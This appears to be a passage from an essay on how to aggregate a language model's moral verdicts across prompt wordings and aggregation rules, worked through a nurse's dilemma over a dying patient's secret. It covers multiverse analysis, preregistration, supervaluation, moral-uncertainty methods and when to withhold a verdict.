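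Todorov and colleagues ran debates in which models seemed to settle on simple rules. These results suggest some caution, because exchanging arguments can make verdicts more uniform without making the reasoning more sensitive to the case.

### Free parameters in idealization

So far, idealized reflection has served as a fixed standard that the aggregate fails to meet, but a defender of the aggregate can question whether that standard is fixed. If idealization also requires choices that the moral question doesn't settle, then perhaps choosing a temperature and a list of wordings is no worse. This is the parity argument, and its premise is largely true.

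An ideal judge's verdict may depend on the order in which the judge receives information. Suppose the judge must read testimony from families who never learned a secret and from patients whose secrets came out. Whichever the judge reads first may affect how the other seems, so two judges who know the same facts could still disagree. Trying every order, the remedy used for order effects among options, is infeasible here because 20 pieces of testimony have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders.

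The amount of reflection is another choice. If a judge should think for a year, it is hard to say why they shouldn't think for ten, or why another panel shouldn't check each step. And the more the process changes the judge, the less obvious it is that the result represents the person who began it. Yudkowsky gives the example of distant future selves who will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand. He thinks this might justify protecting cheesecakes but not urging people to fill their lives with them. That seems sensible, but it doesn't settle how much a judge can change before the result no longer represents the original person.

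Reflective equilibrium needs a weighting too. When a simple principle conflicts with a firm judgment about a case, we have to revise one, and the method doesn't determine which. Smith describes two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who are excellent reasoners and take each other's arguments seriously. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist (someone who bases morality on principles people could justify to one another). To decide which one reasoned from credible premises, we would already need to know what is desirable, which their reasoning was meant to establish. Smith had tried to exclude bad reasoners as guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance, but he now concedes that he couldn't define either fault without assuming the answer. He regards his 1994 argument for convergence as a failure.

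Yudkowsky's proposal has the same difficulty. He allows that different reasonable starting definitions of "volition" might lead to different end points, each of which would approve of itself. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he later described the goal as superposing the possible reflective equilibria of the whole human species and finding what has the most coherent support among them. This version of the goal allows for many equilibria and adds a step to combine them. The order of the steps is also unsettled. The online essay *CEV* argues that people's wishes diverge more the further they are extrapolated, so it would be better to combine them before extrapolating. The choice between the two-stage vote and the vote over cells was of the same kind.

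It is hard to see a neutral way to settle these choices. On a factual question, we could choose the procedure that gets the most answers right. But if the outcome of reflection is what makes a moral answer right, we have no independent answers to check the procedure against. We could use the procedure the judge currently prefers, but the judge may be torn between several or wrong about which is best. Using the one the judge would prefer after reflection presupposes an account of reflection. We could also test whether a procedure returns "yes" when applied to the question of whether to use it, but this test is too weak, because a model that always chose the first option would pass whenever "yes" came first.

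A moral realist, who thinks moral facts don't depend on anyone's attitudes, can avoid part of this problem. On this view, reflection helps us find the right answer but doesn't make it right, so some procedures are more reliable than others at finding it. But we would still have trouble telling which procedures are more reliable on questions where people disagree.

### Whether parity excuses the aggregate

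The parity argument defeats the objection that the aggregate can't represent reflection because it depends on arbitrary choices, since that objection would also rule out most versions of idealized reflection. But the argument doesn't show that the aggregate does what reflection does. If we accept arbitrary choices in both procedures, the aggregate still lacks new facts, revision and criticism of shared biases. Rejecting them in both would leave no standard for the aggregate to stand in for. Either way, the defender needs a separate argument that the two procedures reach similar verdicts.

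Deciding what an ideal judge should experience also seems to be a different kind of choice from setting a model's temperature. Suppose two people disagree about whether the judge should meet the nurse's patient and the family. One thinks that someone who has never seen such grief will underrate it, and the other thinks that someone who has just seen it will overrate it. Both reasons bear on the promise, and either person could persuade the other. Two operators who disagree about whether to set the temperature to 0.7 or 0.8 can discuss sampling error or diversity, but nothing about promises favours either number.

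Idealization includes many choices about what makes someone a better judge, while voting and averaging include few, though not none. Symmetry is a good reason to weight both option orders equally, but nothing obvious favours ten years of reflection over eleven. Still, some choices in aggregation are also moral, such as whether to count "break it, but only after telling the patient" as a separate answer.

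Choices about what improves a judge can also be worse than arbitrary, because they can favour one side. An ideal judge with strong empathy for the family may answer "break", while a strictly detached one may answer "keep". People who already hold a view about the nurse could pick the traits that support it, perhaps sincerely. A temperature of 0.7 is arbitrary, but it need not reflect anyone's moral view unless someone chose it knowing which verdict it produces.

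Correcting factual mistakes is the least controversial part of idealization, since everyone in the dispute has a reason to want the nurse to know whether the family has already heard the secret. Factual accuracy can also be judged by an independent standard. Kazeev and Phan, for example, propose measuring it in a model by calibration tests and forecasting scores instead of by whether raters approve. Voting and averaging can't correct factual mistakes, even though this is the easiest improvement to justify.

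Smith has tried to go further by finding a standard that nobody has to choose. He argues that some kinds of thing have a built-in ranking of better and worse members. A good parasite, for example, is one that succeeds in living off its host. He thinks "agent" is such a kind, and that the best agents are those who most reliably have and use the capacity to do what they have reason to do. From this he hopes to derive moral obligations that apply to every agent capable of reflection. If he succeeds, the important choices in idealization will follow from what agents are, and the parity argument will be much weaker. But it is a large step from being a good example of an agent to being a morally good one, and many philosophers will doubt it.

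Those who don't expect such a proof can still use idealization loosely. Reasonable ways of idealizing may give different answers about the nurse, but all of them rule out telling the secret for amusement, which is useful guidance. One could apply the same test to aggregates and accept only the verdicts that hold under every reasonable setting, as supervaluation does. The answer would still be advice, because even if every idealized version of the nurse would break the promise, she has to decide how much weight to give them, and she would need to know their reasons to do that sensibly.

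### Judging the reasoning instead of the verdict

Snoswell and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by asking how researchers should evaluate models. They argue that matching a reference verdict is usually the wrong test, because reasonable people can disagree about most complex moral questions. Collecting many people's judgments doesn't settle which verdict is correct, because different aggregation methods give different results and there is no way to choose among them. They would judge a model by whether its verdicts fall within a reasonable range, whether it supports them with adequate reasons, whether it treats similar cases alike and whether its mistakes are reasonable.

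Current research is some way from this. Of the 69 papers in their survey, 52 compared models' verdicts with a reference answer, 33 asked for justifications, 27 evaluated the quality of the reasoning, and none tested whether the justifications were the real grounds of the verdicts. Nearly all the papers also gave models cases with the morally relevant features already picked out. The nurse's question is an example, since it mentions little besides a promise, a death and the family's distress. A model could answer it consistently a thousand times and still fail to notice that a promise was at stake in an ordinary conversation about a shift.

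By these standards, a self-consistency vote does best on consistency, but only across repetitions of one question. It includes no reasons, and no single chain of reasoning that reached the winning answer necessarily explains the majority. A synthesized verdict does better because it comes with an argument that people can examine.

Judging the quality of arguments also requires standards. Snoswell and colleagues suggest dividing moral justification into steps and comparing the model with human experts on each. They accept that there are many good theories of moral reasoning and no definitive way to choose among them, so they want researchers to use several. An operator who follows this advice has to decide which theories to include and what counts as an adequate reason. These choices are free parameters, but the arguments about them are moral ones, which the nurse could follow and dispute.

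The standard may also approve more than one verdict. One chain might argue carefully that the patient's trust still matters after the patient's death, and another that a promise no longer binds when keeping it only hurts people the patient loved. If both arguments are adequate, the fact that the model produced one of them in 60% of its chains gives the nurse no further reason to follow it.

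## What can be done about the choices that remain?

An operator who wants one verdict still has to choose wordings, weights and an aggregation rule, and the nurse's question doesn't determine any of them. A specification is one complete set of these choices. Scientists have the same problem when several analyses of one data set are reasonable, and moral philosophers have a version of it when several theories are plausible. Together they offer four responses: fix one specification in advance, run all the specifications and report the spread of verdicts, answer only where all the specifications agree, or combine the specifications as if they were rival moral theories.

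### Fixing the procedure in advance

Researchers preregister a study by publicly committing to its methods and analysis before they collect data. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) argues that experiments on AI models need this more than experiments on people do, because another run takes only seconds and costs pennies. Vaccaro's example is anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. Across 2,430 specifications, which varied choices such as the model family, the system prompt and the handling of outliers, the results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse. A researcher who chose a specification after seeing the results could report almost any conclusion.

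The temptation is even greater with the nurse's question, because trying another aggregation rule requires no new runs. Once the operator has 100 replies for each of the six cells, they can use a spreadsheet to apply every rule to every selection of wordings. An operator who dislikes the answer "keep" can switch to the two-stage vote, get "break", and truthfully say that this rule cancels order effects first. Committing to a rule beforehand prevents this. Researchers using Vaccaro's template also report the exact model version, the full prompts, how they treat refusals, and a history of pilot tests, since they could otherwise explore privately and register only the version that worked.

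Committing to a plan in advance requires only some planning and sometimes reporting an analysis that later looks worse than another. But the result for the nurse still depends on the plan. With all three wordings, an operator who committed to linear pooling reports "keep", while an equally honest one who committed to the two-stage vote reports "break".

Committing to a choice in advance doesn't prevent bias either if the operator can predict its effect. *For Statistical Transparency* (2016) warns that a hypothesis stated in advance can itself drive researchers to construct data that support it. In the study by Choi and colleagues, all 12 models chose a compromise or reframed option more often under a prompt that stressed resolving the conflict than under a neutral one. Anyone who knows this can commit to such a prompt and be fairly sure of its effect. A convention is harder to bias if it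 covers a thousand questions at once, or if its author has no view about the nurse.

### Running every specification

Vaccaro accepts that any single preregistered specification is arbitrary, but replies that researchers can preregister a set of them. In multiverse analysis, which psychologists proposed in 2016, researchers run every specification in the set and report all the results. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) applied this method to an earlier study with four outcomes. Only six of 3,072 specifications matched the original results on all four outcomes, and about a third showed at least one trend in the opposite direction.

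In the nurse case, the operator can use any one of the three wordings, any two, or all three, which makes seven selections. Combining these with the four aggregation rules gives 28 specifications. Each includes both option orders and weights its wordings equally. The table shows pooled probabilities of "break".

| Wordings | Vote over cells | Linear pooling | Logarithmic pooling | Two-stage vote |
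|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tie | Break (0.60) | Break (0.66) | Break |
| 2 | Tie | Break (0.55) | Break (0.56) | Break |
| 3 | Keep | Keep (0.125) | Keep (0.10) | Keep |
| 1 and 2 | Tie | Break (0.575) | Break (0.61) | Break |
| 1 and 3 | Keep | Keep (0.36) | Keep (0.32) | Tie |
| 2 and 3 | Keep | Keep (0.34) | Keep (0.27) | Tie |
| 1, 2 and 3 | Keep | Keep (0.425) | Keep (0.40) | Break |

The totals are 13 for "keep", 10 for "break" and 5 ties. Wordings 1 and 2 each have one cell for "keep" and one for "break", so a vote over cells ties whenever wording 3 is absent. The two-stage vote ties when it combines two wordings with opposite verdicts.

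These 28 results need no extra replies, but a larger multiverse soon would. Using every combination of three temperatures and two prompt formats would raise the number of replies from 600 to 3,600.

The table is most useful for finding the choice that matters. All 13 "keep" results include wording 3. Of the 12 specifications without it, nine give "break" and three tie. Switching between linear and logarithmic pooling never changes the verdict. In real cases, it may be much harder to trace differences in results to particular choices. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which independent teams worked on the same research question, and the choices that the organizers could identify explained only 2.6% of the variation in results.

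The 13 to 10 lead does not give the odds in favour of "keep". Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multicurious*, a guide to multiverse analysis, that a result isn't more likely to be correct because more specifications produce it. The count depends on what is on the list. If the operator adds a near-copy of wording 1, which provides no new information about promises, there are 15 selections and 60 specifications, and the totals become 25 for "keep", 25 for "break" and 10 ties.

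Short and colleagues also distinguish defensible specifications from equivalent ones. A specification is defensible if a researcher could justify using it alone, and two are equivalent if they are interchangeable for the purpose at hand. On a perception test, for example, the share of correct answers and a score corrected for response bias are both standard, but they measure different things. The four aggregation rules differ in a similar way. An operator who only wants the share of users who would be told "break" needs linear pooling and can discard the other three. Someone who wants to know what the model would conclude on reflection has no comparable way to rule any out. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) describes the same persistent difficulty in the sciences, where researchers have to define "reasonable" specifications without rationalizing the choice afterwards.

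### Answering only where all specifications agree

Instead of reporting the spread, the operator could give a verdict only if every admissible specification returns it, and otherwise call the matter indeterminate. The idea comes from supervaluationism, a theory of vague words. "Tall" has no sharp boundary, but a two-metre man is tall wherever a competent speaker might draw the line, so "he is tall" is true. If a man is only slightly above average height, the answer depends on where the line is drawn, so under this theory "he is tall" is neither true nor false.

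On this rule, the 28 specifications leave the nurse's question indeterminate. Reporting that is honest, but operators who follow the rule may often have to give no verdict. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, 35.2% of verdicts on unedited posts changed across three structured prompt formats, so an operator who accepted all three formats would have no answer in about a third of cases. Another comparison added a free-form prompt and used a larger sample that included rewritten posts. There, 55.8% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 73.8% of Qwen2.5's changed. Some of those changes are due to chance or misclassification, since two people who sorted free-form replies into the five verdict categories agreed only 66.1% of the time.

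Adding an admissible specification can remove a verdict but can never create one, so the outcome depends heavily on which specifications are admissible. The two operators discussed earlier disagreed about wording 3, which mentions the patient's trust. The one who excludes it is left with nine specifications for "break", three ties and none for "keep", while the one who admits only wording 3 gets "keep" from all four rules. Both have applied the rule correctly, and their dispute about promising has become a dispute about admissibility. In a tutorial that *ForkSCOPE* mentions, independent raters judge which specifications are equivalent, but the raters may well disagree in the same way.

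Ties cause a further problem because a tied specification doesn't settle anything. In the theory of vagueness, by contrast, each way of drawing the line settles every case, so "he is tall or he isn't" is true even of a borderline man. The operator who excluded wording 3 has to decide whether to count the three ties as disagreement, which would make the question indeterminate, or to ignore them, which would leave "break" unopposed.

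### Treating specifications like moral theories

Supervaluation suits someone who thinks no single specification is the right one. Someone who thinks one is right but doesn't know which could borrow from the literature on moral uncertainty, which is about how to act when several moral theories are plausible.

The best-known proposal is to maximize expected choiceworthiness. For each option, we multiply our credence in each theory by the value that theory gives the option, then add the results. *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness* (Leicht, 2023) gives the example of a white lie, with 50% credence in a consequentialist theory and 50% in a deontological one. If the first theory scores lying at 8 and honesty at 5, and the second scores lying at 0 and honesty at 10, then lying has an expected value of 4 and honesty 7.5, so we should be honest.

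This calculation depends on comparing stakes across theories, which philosophers find hard to justify. If one theory treats breaking a promise as a catastrophe, it can dominate even at low credence. Leicht therefore gives every theory the same total to distribute over the options. Specifications already meet that condition, because the probabilities of "break" and "keep" always add to 1. But a probability of 0.95 for "keep" measures how often the model gives that verdict, not how bad it would be to break the promise. If the operator uses the probabilities as values anyway, gives equal credence to the seven selections and pools each one linearly, the result is 0.425, the same as linear pooling of the three wordings gave.

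Borda voting uses only rankings, so it avoids comparing stakes. Each theory ranks the options, and an option scores points for each rival it beats. With two options, this is almost the same as a majority vote. If each specification gives +1 to its preferred verdict and −1 to the other, or 0 to both in a tie, "keep" scores 3 and "break" scores −3.

Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023), in *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, tried Borda voting on data from the Moral Machine. For 51,122 people who had answered all 13 dilemmas, they measured how well each person's choices fitted six principles, three utilitarian and three deontological. They used these scores to fill a moral parliament, an imagined assembly of 100 delegates in which each theory has seats in proportion to its credence. On average, Borda voting seemed to respect more of the principles than the alternatives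 did, but the results varied so much between dilemmas that the researchers declined to call it an improvement.

Kuilman and colleagues argue that the outcome depends heavily on how someone formulates the principles. They didn't test other formulations, but their own definitions support the point. One principle is to save the most years of life, and they assumed that children are 10, seniors are 60 and everyone lives to 85. One child then has 75 years left, the same as three seniors combined, so the principle favours neither side. If seniors were 65, it would favour the child, and if they were 55, it would favour the seniors. Kuilman and colleagues left out virtue ethics because it was too hard to formalize.

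The parliament is still useful in the nurse's case because it forces the operator to state how confident they are that wording 3 belongs. Suppose the operator is 60% confident that it doesn't. The 12 specifications without it then share 60% of the seats, and the other 16 share 40%. "Break" gets 47.5% of the votes and "keep" gets 32.5%, with the rest tied. The result changes at exactly 50% confidence. Counting all 28 specifications equally also assumes an answer to the disputed moral question, because it gives 12/28 of the weight to those without wording 3, which amounts to 43% confidence that it doesn't belong.

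This works because the patient's trust either matters or doesn't, and a person can be more or less confident about that. It is hard to say what it would mean to be 60% confident in logarithmic pooling, or in a temperature of 0.7, because neither is a claim that could be true or false.

### A rule for combining rules

All these methods lead to a regress. Let f₁, ..., fₖ be aggregation rules, each of which turns the model's answers x into a verdict, and let g be a rule that combines their verdicts. Then

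F(x) = g(f₁(x), ..., fₖ(x))

also turns the model's answers into a verdict, so F is another aggregation rule. It belongs on the list with the others, and choosing it needs as much justification as choosing any of them.

The candidates for g also disagree on the nurse's question. Taking the most common result gives "keep", which 13 of the 28 specifications return. Requiring more than half of the specifications to agree therefore gives no verdict. Requiring all of them to agree gives "indeterminate", and the parliament with 60% confidence gives "break". Voting among these four rules would be a fifth rule, and that choice would need justifying too. Vaccaro suggests that researchers register the aggregation rule along with the multiverse, which stops the regress by convention but doesn't show that the chosen rule is right.

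The regress causes no problem when the specifications agree. Suppose the patient had instead sworn the nurse to secrecy about a gas leak in the family's home, and the model answered "break" more than 90% of the time in all six cells. All four rules would then return "break" for any selection and weighting of the wordings, and so would any g that respects unanimity. Premise-based voting is an exception because it can return a conclusion that every chain rejects. The operator doesn't have to justify choosing among the rules that return "break", but their agreement doesn't make the verdict correct.

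### When to abstain

If the specifications disagree, the operator needs a threshold for withholding a verdict. Several thresholds sound reasonable, but they treat the nurse's question differently.

| The operator gives a verdict if | Result |
|---|---|
| It is the most common among the 28 specifications | Keep |
| More than half of the specifications return it | Abstain |
| All specifications return it | Abstain |
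| Linear pooling gives it more than 0.60 | Abstain |
| Logarithmic pooling gives it more than 0.60 | Keep |
| At least 90% of replies in the user's own cell agree | Break, keep or abstain, depending on the cell |

The two pooling rules give "keep" scores of 0.575 and 0.604, which fall on either side of the same threshold. The last test takes the least computation but is the most misleading. It returns "break" to a user who types wording 1 with "break" first, "keep" to one who types wording 3 with "keep" first, and no verdict to anyone else.

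Real data also suggest that agreement across runs of one prompt is only a rough guide to whether a verdict will survive rewording. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* measured disagreement across repeated runs by entropy, scaled from 0 to 1. At an entropy of about 0.05, where a model almost always repeats its verdict, rewriting the story was still predicted to change 15% to 25% of verdicts. At 0.4, roughly a two-to-one split between two verdicts, the prediction rose to between 35% and 55%. Abstaining on split votes would therefore remove the most fragile verdicts but leave many that a rewrite could change. The correlations between entropy and changed verdicts were modest, from 0.23 to 0.49 in the paper's results section, although its abstract gives higher figures.

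Another warning sign is a reasoning chain in which the model rechecks its conclusion or considers an alternative. In tests of three reasoning models, verdicts matched across prompt formats 37.9% of the time on dilemmas where this happened under every format, and 76.2% of the time where it never happened. But the operator can't rely on the model alone to decide when to abstain, because how often models abstain depends on the prompt. On unedited posts, models withheld a verdict in 21.0% of replies to the free-form prompt and only 0.2% of replies when the prompt asked for an explanation followed by a verdict.

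In principle, the threshold should depend on how bad a wrong verdict is compared with no verdict. If a wrong verdict is four times as bad, the operator should answer only when the chance of error is below 25%. But the operator knows only how often the model answers "keep", not how often that answer is wrong. One mistake may also be worse than the other. A nurse who stays silent can often tell the family later, but one who tells them can't take it back. That is a fair reason to demand more agreement for "break" than for "keep", but it is a moral reason, and the operator should state it openly when setting the threshold.

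### What to tell the nurse

The nurse shouldn't receive a confident "keep" if the operator knows that a reasonable change of method would have produced "break". She couldn't detect the problem from the tone of the reply. In the Reddit study, changing the story's viewpoint altered more verdicts than the other rewrites, but it also made the explanations slightly more assertive.

The full table wouldn't help her much either. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) notes that a large number of alternatives can overwhelm readers and hide meaningful effects. Short and colleagues hold the people who ran a multiverse responsible for interpreting it. "13 of 28" would probably mislead her, since she would naturally read it as a probability.

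She would learn more from being told which choice divides the results. The operator could tell her that the model usually favours keeping the promise when the question mentions the patient's trust and breaking it when the question doesn't, and then give the best reason on each side. The operator could also ask whether the patient was relying on her silence, because she may have that information and the model doesn't. If she has to act before anyone can answer, the operator may still recommend silence because she can reverse it later, provided the reply states that reason and doesn't present "keep" as the result of a vote.
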